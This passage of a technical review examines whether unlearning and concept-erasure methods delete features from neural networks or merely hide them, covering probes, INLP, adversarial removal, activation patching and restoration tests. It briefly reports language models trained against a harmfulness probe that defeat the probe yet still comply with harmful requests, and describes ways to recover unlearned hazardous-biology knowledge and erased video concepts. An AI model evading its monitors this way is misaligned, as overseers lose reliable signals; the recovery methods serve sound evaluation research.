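which is lowest at y = t/17. If the decoder already reconstructs B as well as it can, dividing B's decoder weights and bias by 17 minimises the new loss. This only rescales the output, so it still ranks inputs as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.853 in these 30 networks.

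In practice, training usually pushed the output further, to zero for almost every input. In a larger set of 100 antipodal networks, the output's AUROC fell to 0.505. A small positive output would have given a lower loss, but ReLU passes back no gradient when its input is negative, so training can get stuck at zero.

### Restoring one bias

When an input contains only B, at strength m, the input to the final ReLU is qm + b, where q is how strongly B affects its own output and b is that output's bias. In all 100 networks, q was still positive after suppression, so B still raised this sum, but usually not above zero. For example, suppose q = 1 and suppression lowers b from −0.1 to −1.2. An input with B at strength 0.8 used to give 0.7, but now gives −0.4, which the ReLU turns into zero.

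Samanta and colleagues restored the old value of this one bias and changed nothing else. The AUROC rose from 0.505 to 0.815. At a threshold chosen to give about 1% false alarms, the output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. A bias shifts every score by the same amount, so it can't improve their order. The decoder's weighted sum must therefore have kept most of its information about B while the output was silent.

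A larger output alone would have been poor evidence of recovery. As a control, the team replaced the final ReLU with an absolute value, which also makes the clipped scores visible. With the numbers above, an input with only B gives |−0.4| = 0.4. An input with only A at the same strength gives |−0.8 − 1.2| = 2, because A pushes the score in the opposite direction, so the output is larger for the wrong feature. In all 100 networks, the altered output ranked every A-only input above every B-only input, and on mixed inputs its AUROC was 0.159. Its average on an empty input was 0.77. Someone who tested only inputs containing B would have seen the output rise and might have called it recovery.

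No decoder could recover B perfectly from this hidden layer, because representing A and B in opposite directions preserves only the difference between their strengths. An input with A at 0.3 and no B gives the same activation as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, if the other features are the same. When both features were present, the mean squared error on B was still high, at 0.375, after the bias was restored.

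B could be hidden even when A and B did not point in opposite directions. At each of 15 angles between them, from perpendicular to opposite, restoring the bias gave an average AUROC between 0.810 and 0.817. Restoring the bias worked less well in 30 networks that had learned their own encoder, where the AUROC was 0.795 before suppression, 0.540 after it and 0.658 with the bias restored. In networks with a second, trainable hidden layer, restoring the bias brought the AUROC to only 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. Restoring B's decoder weights as well raised this to 0.688, but could not reverse the changes in the layer below.

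### When the hidden layer can change

With a fixed encoder, the information about B had to survive in the hidden layer, so the team repeated the suppression with a trainable encoder. The length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. B was gone by two tests: restoring the old bias gave an AUROC of 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on the hidden layer fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

A more flexible probe, built from many small decision trees, still scored 0.722, compared with 0.931 with the fixed encoder. One likely reason it still detected B is that the inputs are so sparse. The other 15 features are all absent in 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, of inputs. In those cases, the activation is exactly zero without B and slightly different from zero with it. A probe that separated only these inputs and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.69.

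Adding random noise equal to 10% of the activations' original size reduced the tree probe's score to 0.502, compared with 0.915 for the fixed encoder with the same noise. The remaining trace of B was therefore real but very fragile. Samanta and colleagues call the noise a stress test because nothing like it occurs in the network itself. Saying that B was deleted would be false for clean activations but reasonable if the criterion for deletion includes this much noise.

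To find out which part of the loss had weakened B, they then took the 30 networks with a suppressed output and a fixed encoder, made the encoder trainable, and continued training in three ways.

| Further training | Length of B's direction | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| The 15 other outputs, B in the inputs | 0.003 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
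| The 15 other outputs, B set to zero | 0.200 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| B's output only, with its penalty | 0.176 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

The penalty on B's output barely changed B's direction. Training the other outputs, with B's output no longer in the loss, nearly eliminated that direction, but only if B occurred in the inputs. When B was always zero, its direction kept its length. The linear probe's score still fell to 0.702, because the directions of other features had changed and now interfered more with B.

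Samanta and colleagues explain the effect with a short theorem. Let v be B's direction, σ² the variance of B's strength and n the number of outputs. Let C describe how the other outputs respond to a small shift in the hidden layer. Their average squared error is then

L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) · E|Cv|².

To see why, let a be the other outputs' error when B is at its average strength, and ξ the difference between B's actual and average strength. The full error is a + ξCv, and its square is |a|² + 2ξ a·Cv + ξ²|Cv|². Because ξ averages to zero and B is independent of the other features, the middle term averages to zero. The last term averages to σ²E|Cv|². B only adds noise to the other outputs, so training them shrinks v. Any part of v that doesn't affect them, where Cv = 0, stays as it was.

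During normal training, B's output counteracts this pressure because it depends on v. Without the penalty, B remained detectable in comparison networks with a trainable encoder (linear-probe AUROC 0.784). Once suppression has clipped B's output to zero, that output sends back almost no gradient, and the other outputs can weaken v. In this network, hiding the feature at the output therefore allowed further training to remove most of it from the hidden layer.

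The theorem assumes that C does not depend on B and that B is independent of the retained features. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a large model. Knowledge of dangerous viruses, for instance, is closely related to ordinary biology. If B helps predict something the network still has to output, training can preserve part of B.

The experiments also used synthetic data and a hidden layer of only four numbers. Restoring the bias required knowing its value from before suppression. Samanta and colleagues tried a similar intervention on a small transformer, where raising one token's bias increased its probability from 0.0031 to 0.0035. Raising a token's bias always makes that token more probable, so this increase is not evidence of a hidden feature.

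### Features that adversarial training drops

Adversarial training may be a clearer case of training that drops features. It adds adversarial examples to the training data, which are inputs with changes too small for people to notice that still cause a network to make an error. Superposition may make such attacks easier, because an attacker can slightly activate many features whose directions overlap with the target feature's, and the small effects add up.

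Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension. With the same number of active latents, SAEs also reconstructed activations more accurately in versions of ResNet-18 that were more robust to attack. This is only indirect evidence that the more robust versions have less superposition, because nobody can count a real model's features directly.

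Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, examined which features disappear. He used the same kind of toy network but made 30 of the features strong and 70 weak, by multiplying their values by 6 and 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features. Ordinary training dropped none of the 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

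This result is less surprising given how large the attacks were relative to the weak features. An attack could change the input by up to 10% of its average length, or roughly 1 in this setup, while an active weak feature had a value of about 0.2. An attacker could easily hide such a feature or create a false one, so the network did better to ignore it. Elimadi notes that the results can depend on the ratio between strong and weak features. He also chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training was known to drop more features than ordinary training.

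Elimadi counts a feature as dropped if the length of its direction is below 0.01. By that rule, B would also count as dropped in the networks with a trainable encoder, although a tree probe could still detect it there. But his decoder uses the same weights as the encoder, so large outgoing weights can't compensate for a short direction. A direction of length 0.01 passes on only 0.01², or one ten-thousandth, of its feature's strength to the matching output. The networks had clearly stopped reconstructing the weak features, but without a probe on the hidden layer we don't know if any trace remained.

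Adversarial training can either reduce or increase the number of features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that it cut the number by up to 60% in networks that distinguished ten classes of images, but as much as doubled it in networks that distinguished only two. Narrow networks tended to lose features, while wide ones tended to gain them. In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their features, while deep layers gained up to four times as many. The paper suggests that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while a network without spare capacity has to lose some.

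These counts come from SAEs and are not literal numbers of features. The study takes each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation and computes

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

If 100 latents are equally active, F is 100. If one of them disappears, F falls to 99, and if it instead shrinks to 1% of its former activity, F falls to 99.06. A fall in F doesn't show whether training has deleted a feature or only made it very weak.

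## What happens when a feature is removed by optimising against a probe?

When developers remove a feature by optimising against a probe, that probe ends up performing at chance, but a newly trained probe can often still find the feature. The removal can also damage features correlated with the removed one. The two main methods are iterative nullspace projection, which edits the activations of a finished network, and adversarial removal, which changes the network during training.

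### Projecting out one probe after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe with weights w to predict the feature.
2. Replace every activation x with x − (w·x / w·w) w, which removes the part of x that lies along w.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations. If it does better than always guessing the most common class, project out its direction too, and continue until a new probe fails.

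After the projection, the old probe gives every input the same score, but another direction may still predict the feature, as in the four-point dataset used earlier to compare linear probes. Inputs with the feature have the activations (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and inputs without it have (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The best probe subtracts the first number from the second, so w = (−1, 1). Projecting this out moves the inputs with the feature to (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and those without it to (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). The class means still differ, so a second round removes the direction (1, 1), and all four points end up at (0, 0). The closed-form eraser LEACE removed the feature from the same points without changing the first number.

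Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They ranked words by how far their embeddings lie along the direction from "she" to "he", then labelled the 7,500 words at the "he" end as male-biased and the 7,500 at the "she" end as female-biased. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, although an SVM with a curved boundary was at chance. The researchers had expected some nonlinear probe to succeed, because INLP is designed to stop only linear ones.

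Many rounds of projection can also destroy unrelated information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, removed grammatical relations from BERT's activations. INLP took 779 projections, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 8.7%. But 779 random projections lowered it further, to 4.7%, so the drop is no evidence that BERT relied on grammatical relations. Mean projection needed only 41 directions and lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while 41 random projections left it at 94.0%. This is much better evidence that the removed information mattered. On word embeddings, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one mean projection protected against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

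### Why the number of rounds does not measure a concept

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from their experiments that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that this kind of count depends on the choice of coordinates.

Suppose we describe each activation in the four-point dataset by the difference between its two numbers (the second minus the first), followed by the original first number. This loses no information, and a network could compensate by adjusting the next layer's weights. The points with the feature become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and those without it become (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The best probe now uses only the difference. Removing the difference makes the class means equal, so INLP stops after one round instead of two.

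Jin and colleagues proved the same result for normally distributed activations. If one number carries the concept and another is irrelevant, adding any multiple of the irrelevant number to the first raises the count of directions INLP removes from one to two. In an eight-dimensional example where the concept needed two directions, INLP removed two when the coordinates were only rotated, but all eight under each of 200 transformations that also stretched the space. They then tested INLP on a video model's activations, where the concept was whether a hand was touching an object. After ten rounds of INLP, new probes had an average AUROC of 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776 in stretched ones.

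INLP can still protect against linear probes in any of these coordinate systems. But if a developer finds 40 directions for a topic before unlearning and 20 after, the difference may come from a change of coordinates rather than partial removal.

### Training a network to defeat a probe

Adversarial removal is different from the adversarial training described earlier, which adds altered inputs to the training data. Here the adversary is a probe that trains alongside the network. An encoder turns the input into an activation, a classifier uses the activation for the main task, and the adversary uses it to predict the unwanted feature. The adversary minimises its own loss L_adv, while the encoder minimises

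L_task − λ · L_adv,

so it does better when the adversary does worse. The number λ sets how much this counts. In practice, a special layer between encoder and adversary passes activations forward unchanged but multiplies the training signal by −λ on its way back.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, first clearly warned about this method. They trained encoders on about 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The unwanted feature was the tweet author's race (with dialect as a proxy), gender or age. Half of the tweets belonged to each class, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

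In the experiment on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data it was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture on the same tweets. It reached 56.0% on 10,000 held-out tweets, where guessing would seldom be off by more than one point. On tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. New probes did better than chance in the other experiments too:

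| Main task | Unwanted feature | New probe, no adversary | New probe, after adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The method did remove some information, especially about race, but much less than the adversary's score suggested. Making the adversary larger or increasing λ did not help with race and sentiment. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new probe's score to 54.8%, but with ten the network failed to learn the main task.

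In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) questioned what the new probes had found. After adversarial removal, their probes had an accuracy of about 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age on tweets from the original collection by new authors. On other tweets, blogs and reviews, accuracy was between 48% and 53%, except for age in blogs, where it was 55%. Even without adversarial removal, a probe's accuracy for age fell from 67.9% on the original collection to about 51% elsewhere. The probes had apparently learned patterns peculiar to one collection of tweets. That is a good reason to test new probes on other data, but a probe trained on the blogs might have done better. Barrett and colleagues also did not retest race, which had leaked the most in one of the original experiments.

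### Why a probe picks up the wrong feature

Both methods assume that the probe's direction is the feature's direction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this assumption can be false even when the true feature alone is enough for perfect accuracy.

Their proof concerns maximum-margin probes. These choose the weights w that make the closest correctly classified input as far as possible from the boundary. With labels y of 1 and −1, and a boundary through the origin, they maximise

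the smallest value of y(w·z) / |w| over all activations z.

Logistic regression approaches the same solution after long training if a linear boundary separates the classes.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that represents profession in one dimension and gender in another. In the invented values below, the first number is positive for nurses and negative for surgeons, and the second is positive for women and negative for men.

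| Person | Activation | First number after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Woman, nurse | (1, 3) | −1 |
| Woman, surgeon | (−1, 3) | −2 |
| Man, surgeon | (−1, −1) | 0 |
| Man, surgeon | (−1, −3) | 1 |
| Man, nurse | (1, −3) | 2 |

A gender probe could use only the second number and be right every time, with a margin of 1. The closest points to its boundary are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where profession agrees with gender. Tilting the probe's direction by a small angle θ towards profession increases the distance of these points from 1 to cos θ + sin θ, or about 1 + θ. Two of the other points, (−1, 3) and (1, −3), move closer to the boundary, but they start at a distance of 3. The margin is largest at a tilt of 45 degrees, which gives w = (1, 1) and a margin of 1.41. So the probe uses profession even though this doesn't improve its accuracy.

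INLP then projects out (1, 1), which replaces the first number p with (p − g)/2, where g is the second number. Before this projection, a profession classifier that used only the sign of the first number was perfectly accurate and did not depend on gender. Now it classifies the woman at (1, 3) as a surgeon and the man at (−1, −3) as a nurse, because no woman has a positive first number and no man has a negative one. A second round removes the one remaining direction, along with the network's remaining information about profession.

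Adversarial removal can also fail to remove a feature. Kumar and colleagues proved that an encoder can mix gender into its output in a way that increases the margin on profession without making a gender probe more accurate. Training may therefore produce this encoder rather than one that leaves gender out.

The proofs assume that the original features are neatly separated and fixed, so the team also ran experiments without these assumptions. They applied INLP to classifiers trained on data in which the unwanted concept never varied, so the classifiers did not use it. A perfect removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. In one dataset, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of words like "never". INLP reduced the classifier to chance accuracy at every nonzero correlation between task and concept. On two sets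 of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

Stopping early did not always help. On an artificial dataset, the task was to find number words, the unwanted concept was sentence length, and the two labels agreed 80% of the time. By the round when accuracy began to fall, changing sentence length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP. Adversarial removal only partly reduced reliance on the concept in the contradiction task and did not noticeably reduce it on the tweets. It also caused a classifier that had not used the concept to start using it.

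INLP does less damage if the developer accounts for the correlation. In an experiment on biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each gender probe on people from a single profession. They did this to hide gender within professions as well as overall, but it also stops the probe from using profession as a clue. After up to 300 rounds of INLP, they retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations. Its accuracy with BERT fell only from 80.9% to 75.2%.

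Correlation also complicates the evaluation. If 80% of contradictions contain a negation word and 80% of other pairs don't, a new probe can still predict negation with 80% accuracy from activations that encode only contradiction. Testing whether the activations still encode negation itself requires data in which the two labels are independent.

### When a test becomes a training target

A failed probe is normally evidence that a feature has been removed, because a probe usually succeeds when the feature is there. This does not hold if training rewarded the network for making that probe fail, because the network can learn to encode the feature in a way the probe does not detect. The probe would then probably fail whether or not the feature was gone, so its score barely changes the probability of removal.

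In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training language models against a fixed probe for harmfulness reduced the probe's loss to zero, but the models still complied with harmful requests. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, the models became much less harmful. Even so, the training did not remove the feature. New linear probes could still detect harmfulness in these models with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models.

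A test can also stop being independent without being part of the loss. If a developer tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the lowest probe score, they are more likely to pick a setting that happens to defeat that probe. Elazar and Goldberg's result of 54.8% with five adversaries was the best of more than a dozen settings on the same held-out tweets, so it may be slightly optimistic. Jin and colleagues left the results on their official test data out of their main evidence because they had evaluated 1,865 configurations on that data.

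### What fresh and stronger probes achieve

Defenders of these methods can reply that the training probe was never meant to be the final test. Elazar and Goldberg recommend training a separate probe afterwards, preferably on unseen data. This catches failures like the one they found, where a new probe of the same kind was enough to recover the feature.

But testing with a new copy of the probe is not always enough. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) removed gender from word embeddings by optimising against probes with curved boundaries, whose shape depends on a formula called a kernel. When they tested with the same kernel they had used for removal, average accuracy at predicting gender was between 49% and 75% across kernels. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% in every case, and even a kernel from the same family with different settings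 could reach 98%. The final test therefore needs several kinds of probe, including some unlike those used in the removal.

If one of these probes succeeds on new data without relying on a correlated feature, the feature is still in that layer. If they all fail, that is much better evidence of removal than the training probe's failure, but it covers only the probes and data tried. Even a strong probe may fail to learn a feature that is there, as Akbari and colleagues found. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described removal against nonlinear predictors in general as still largely an open problem. A developer can keep the final test independent by choosing the probes and setting aside the data before removal begins. If the result leads to another round of training, the next test needs new data and preferably other kinds of probe.

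## Can restoring internal activity tell hidden from deleted?

Restoring internal activity can show that a network kept a feature, but only if the test doesn't supply the feature. Many restoration tests copy activations from the original model into the treated one, so the recovered behaviour may come from the copied activations. A failed restoration is weak evidence of deletion, since the test may have restored the wrong signal, or the later layers may no longer be able to use the right one.

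### Readable and used

A successful probe shows that a signal is readable, but not that the network uses it. Deleting the signal tests whether a behaviour depends on it, and restoring or amplifying it tests whether it is enough to bring back a lost behaviour. The recovery also has to be selective, because an edit that makes a classifier answer "bird" for every photograph has not restored its ability to recognise birds.

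Tests that use two models can combine them in two ways. Let h be the layers up to some point and g the layers after it, with subscript 0 for the original model and 1 for the treated one. The original model computes g₀(h₀(x)), and the treated model computes g₁(h₁(x)).

| Combination | What a recovery shows |
|---|---|
| g₁(h₀(x)) | The treated model's later layers can still use the original's activations |
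| g₀(h₁(x)) | The treated model's earlier layers still produce activations that the original's later layers can use |

The two combinations can give different results. For the digit classifier whose owner deleted the output unit for 3, the first combination never outputs "3", while the second recognises threes as well as the classifier did before the deletion.

### Restoring birds to an image classifier

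Jang and colleagues tested 12 unlearning methods on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. It came pretrained on a large image collection, and they fine-tuned it on two sets of photographs with ten classes each. The class to forget was birds in CIFAR-10 and gas pumps in ImageNette. They ran the test separately at layers 8, 9 and 10:

1. Run images through the model and record which latents of a TopK SAE are active on each patch. Discard latents that are always or never active.
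2. Score each remaining latent for the class with F1 = 2PR/(P + R). P is the share of the latent's activations that fall on the class, and R is the share of the class on which the latent is active. With P = 0.8 and R = 0.9, F1 is about 0.85.
3. Keep the best 20 latents for birds, or the best 40 for gas pumps.
4. Pair the latents of the original and treated models with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one matching overall.
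5. Run the same image through both models and change each selected latent in the treated model from h_unl to h_unl + α(h_orig − h_unl), with α = 10.
6. Decode the result and pass it through the treated model's remaining layers.

They first checked that the original model used these latents. Setting the 20 bird latents to zero lowered accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 points, depending on the layer, and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than 0.3 points. This is good evidence that the model used the latents selectively for birds, and a probe could not have provided it.

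The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the three layers after restoration. Before restoration, accuracy on gas pumps was below 1% for every method.

| Method | How it unlearns | Birds before | Birds restored | Gas pumps restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | Trains the pretrained model without the class | 0% | 95.7–99.6% | 43.4–99.0% |
| Finetune | Continues training on the retain set | 46.9% | 45.9–94.0% | 0.7–84.7% |
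| AdvNegGrad | Raises the loss on the forget set, lowers it on the retain set | 0% | 100% | 1.0–82.0% |
| RandomLabel | Trains on wrong labels for the forget set | 0% | 100% | 4.3–99.8% |
| Bad-T | Imitates an incompetent model on the forget set | 9.5% | 0–0.6% | 1.2–7.4% |
| SCRUB | Moves away from the original's answers on the forget set | 6.0% | 100% | 0.3–95.9% |
| SalUn | Changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set | 0% | 63.3–96.3% | 33.2–100% |
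| CF-K | Fine-tunes only the last k layers | 12.2% | 0.1–27.2% | 0–0.2% |
| EU-K | Resets and retrains the last k layers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L1-Sparse | Fine-tunes with a penalty on the weights | 0% | 97.6–99.4% | 84.7–96.9% |
| SSD | Shrinks weights important to the forget set | 1.3% | 2.2–48.3% | 13.6–38.6% |
| UNSIR | Trains on damaging noise, then repairs the model | 0% | 38.5–86.7% | 20.8–82.3% |

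Jang and colleagues conclude that most of the methods suppress the class and that EU-K deletes it. The results for Retrain and EU-K give reasons to doubt both claims.

### What a high or low score can mean

Jang and colleagues attribute Retrain's high score to bird features that survived from pretraining. But the test also injects values from the original model, and the strength of 10 makes them far larger than they were in either model. For example, if a latent is 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the treated model, the formula sets it to 0.5 + 10 × (2 − 0.5) = 15.5.

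The retrained model's CIFAR-10 training also included no photographs labelled "bird", so nothing in that training would have connected bird features to that output. An accuracy above 95% is therefore surprising. One possible explanation is that the amplified latents lower the scores of the other nine classes until "bird" has the highest score. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because its recovery procedure raised accuracy on the forgotten class from 0% to between 12% and 54% even in retrained classifiers.

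A simple control would inject the original model's latents from a photograph of a bird while the treated model processes a photograph of a truck. If the treated model answers "bird", the answer came from the injected latents. A second control would amplify the treated model's own latents without using any values from the original. If the model then recognises birds and still recognises trucks, it must have kept a usable distinction between them. Attributing that distinction to pretraining would also require a comparison model whose pretraining data contained no birds.

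The score of 0% for EU-K is just as ambiguous. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022), which introduced the method, specifies that it freezes every layer before the last k. If those frozen layers encoded information about birds, they still do, and EU-K hasn't deleted the class from all layers. The new final layers may just be unable to use that information.

Another problem is that the formula injects only the difference between the two models' activity. If the tested layer is frozen, h_orig equals h_unl and the test injects nothing. The digit classifier without its output unit would fail to recover for the same reason, so the most obvious case of suppression would count as deletion.

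### Recovery through a route the model never used

A strong or carefully chosen edit can also produce the right answer through connections that are normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. In a version with simple numbers, an input x gives the activations (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit doesn't affect the output, and the second is zero for every input.

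Suppose a researcher wants the network to treat the input 1 as 5, and replaces only the part of the activation along the direction (1, 1, 0). This adds (2, 2, 0) to the activation (1, 0, 1), giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as intended, but the whole effect passed through the second unit, which the network never uses. The paper recommends repeating the edit with only the part of the direction that can affect the output. Here that part is the second unit, which is zero for both inputs, so the repeated edit has no effect and shows that the first result was an illusion.

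*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes the same pattern in a language model. An illusory direction reduced a measure of the original answer by 46.7%, while replacing the component's whole output changed it by only 8%. The paper also notes that Wu and co-authors replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

Large edits increase the risk. Grant, Han and colleagues showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that common interventions often produce activations unlike any the model produces naturally. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate hidden pathways. They mention experiments that multiplied features by up to 15, so a strength of 10 is not unusual, but it is large enough to need checking.

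In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to measure how often interventions succeed for the wrong reason. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed later activations outside their natural range. Liu and Chen trained directions to change the model's answer on a task about gendered pronouns. When the pathways were visible in individual units, they supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the successful edits.

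The distance between an edited activation and its nearest natural neighbours did not identify these cases on the pronoun task (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46). Liu and Chen did better by holding later units within their natural ranges and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. This raised the AUROC to 0.82 or more, but it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when only the combination of units was unnatural. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unnatural activity in individual units, which suggests that the problem is rare for ordinary edits. But in Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% for one kind of trained direction, which was not allowed to use the main directions at that layer.

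### Whose knowledge returns?

In language models too, copying activations can restore knowledge after unlearning. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that restoring activations and the state of the attention components largely brought back the model's answers. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) tested where such answers come from, using four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

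The original model answered 65% of the questions correctly. RMU, a method that pushes activations on the forbidden topic towards random values, reduced this to about 30%. When Sharma and Trivedi replaced the treated model's activations at layer 6 with the original's, accuracy returned to 63%. They then repeated the replacement, but gave the original model the same question with the options in a different order, so that the correct answer had a different letter. The treated model chose the letter that was correct in the original's version 61% of the time and the letter that was correct in its own version only 13%, so the answer had come from the original's activations.

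They next looked for knowledge in the treated model alone. They subtracted its average activation on general questions from its average on biology questions, and removed the resulting direction at one layer. Accuracy on held-out biology questions rose from 31% to 49%, while accuracy on general questions barely changed. A random vector of the same size had no effect. With a second unlearning method, ELM, biology accuracy rose similarly, from 24% to 39%. This is much better evidence that some knowledge survived, because the intervention used nothing from the original model. The test may also underestimate what survived, since removing one direction can't undo every change that unlearning made.

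*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026), by three of Jang's co-authors, uses the opposite combination. It puts the treated model's activations into the original's later layers and measures how much the log-probability of the correct answer drops. The original's later layers may supply some of the answer themselves, so the paper's score divides this drop by the drop caused by activations from a model trained without the forget set. For one answer at layer 13, the drops were 0.299 and 1.299, so only 23% of the knowledge counted as erased there. Reading the same layer directly through the model's output weights had suggested complete erasure. The score distinguished 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it with an AUROC of 0.971. This is strong evidence that the score responds to the knowledge itself, at least for short facts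 about fictitious authors.

### Neurons that suppress an answer

Unlearning can also leave the original signal in place and add an opposing one. If some neurons raise the score of an answer by 3 and training adds others that lower it by 3, the answer disappears, but anything that disrupts the new neurons can bring it back. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this pattern by estimating each neuron's influence on the probability P of the forgotten answer:

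influence = activation × slope of P with respect to that activation

A neuron's positive influence supports the answer, and its negative influence opposes it. If unlearning erased the knowledge, the positive influences should shrink. But for most of the methods the researchers tested, the negative influences grew by much more than the positive ones shrank. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons".

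This measure relies on slopes, which depend on P itself. With two possible answers, the slope is proportional to P(1 − P), which rises from 0.09 to 0.21 when P falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Positive and negative influences can therefore both grow even if the hidden neurons haven't changed. A more direct test would set the suspected neurons to zero and check whether the forgotten answer returns while other answers stay the same.

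Yang and colleagues also designed a remedy, SSIUU, which penalises changes in negative influences during unlearning. They then retrained Llama-3.2 models on a tenth of the forgotten questions and tested them on others that the models had answered wrongly after unlearning. Accuracy rose from 0% to between 18% and 68% for six existing methods, but only to 15% for SSIUU. The questions had three options, so a model that guessed would score about 33%. Four of the six methods exceeded that level, which is better evidence of surviving knowledge than the rise from zero. SSIUU was less effective on a dataset about fictitious authors, where a measure of overlap with the forgotten answers rose from 18% to 32% after retraining. For the method SSIUU builds on, the overlap rose from 19% to 45%.

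### Recovery through the input alone

A test can also search for an input that brings the behaviour back, without editing any weights or activations. *PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) does this for text-to-video models. It freezes the treated model and trains a few artificial words, each a list of numbers used in place of a real word's embedding. Training adjusts these numbers until the model can reconstruct the original model's videos of the erased concept.

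They tested three erasure methods. NegPrompt adds instructions about what to avoid, SAFREE weakens the concept's influence while the model runs, and T2VUnlearning changes the weights. On the model CogVideoX-2B, they measured how often a detector found nudity and how often a classifier recognised the requested object, averaged over ten kinds of object.

| Method | Nudity, erased | Nudity, after search | Objects, erased | Objects, after search |
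|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegPrompt | 42.8% | 56.2% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| SAFREE | 35.2% | 56.2% | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| T2VUnlearning | 19.6% | 28.9% | 7.4% | 10.3% |
| No erasure | 56.1% | – | 56.2% | – |

Xie and colleagues argue that any recovery must come from the frozen weights. This claim is too strong, because the artificial words are also trained on the reference videos. The method for training these words comes from textual inversion, which people use to make a model depict a subject of their choice. A model might build an erased object out of the shapes and textures of other objects. Running the same search on a model that never learned the concept would show how much recovery this can produce.

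They are more cautious about negative results and write that "failure to recover does not prove complete removal". Their own data confirm this. NegPrompt and SAFREE leave the weights unchanged, so the original knowledge is still there, yet the search recovered only part of the models' ability to depict objects. For the tench, a fish, the original model's videos passed the classifier 36% of the time. With SAFREE, the rate was 0.3% both before and after the search. The small recovery with T2VUnlearning is therefore only weak evidence that the weights lost the concept.

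### Toxic language after preference training

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave an early example of a language model that kept the components for a behaviour after training had reduced it. They trained GPT-2 medium with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred continuations more likely and rejected ones less likely. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic language, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

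Each neuron in a feedforward layer has a key vector k and a value vector v. It adds σ(x·k)·v to the activation, where x is the layer's input and σ is a function that is close to zero for negative inputs. Lee and colleagues found value vectors that promoted insults and obscenities, and training hardly changed them. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. Many small changes to the weights had shifted x so that it activated the toxic neurons less.

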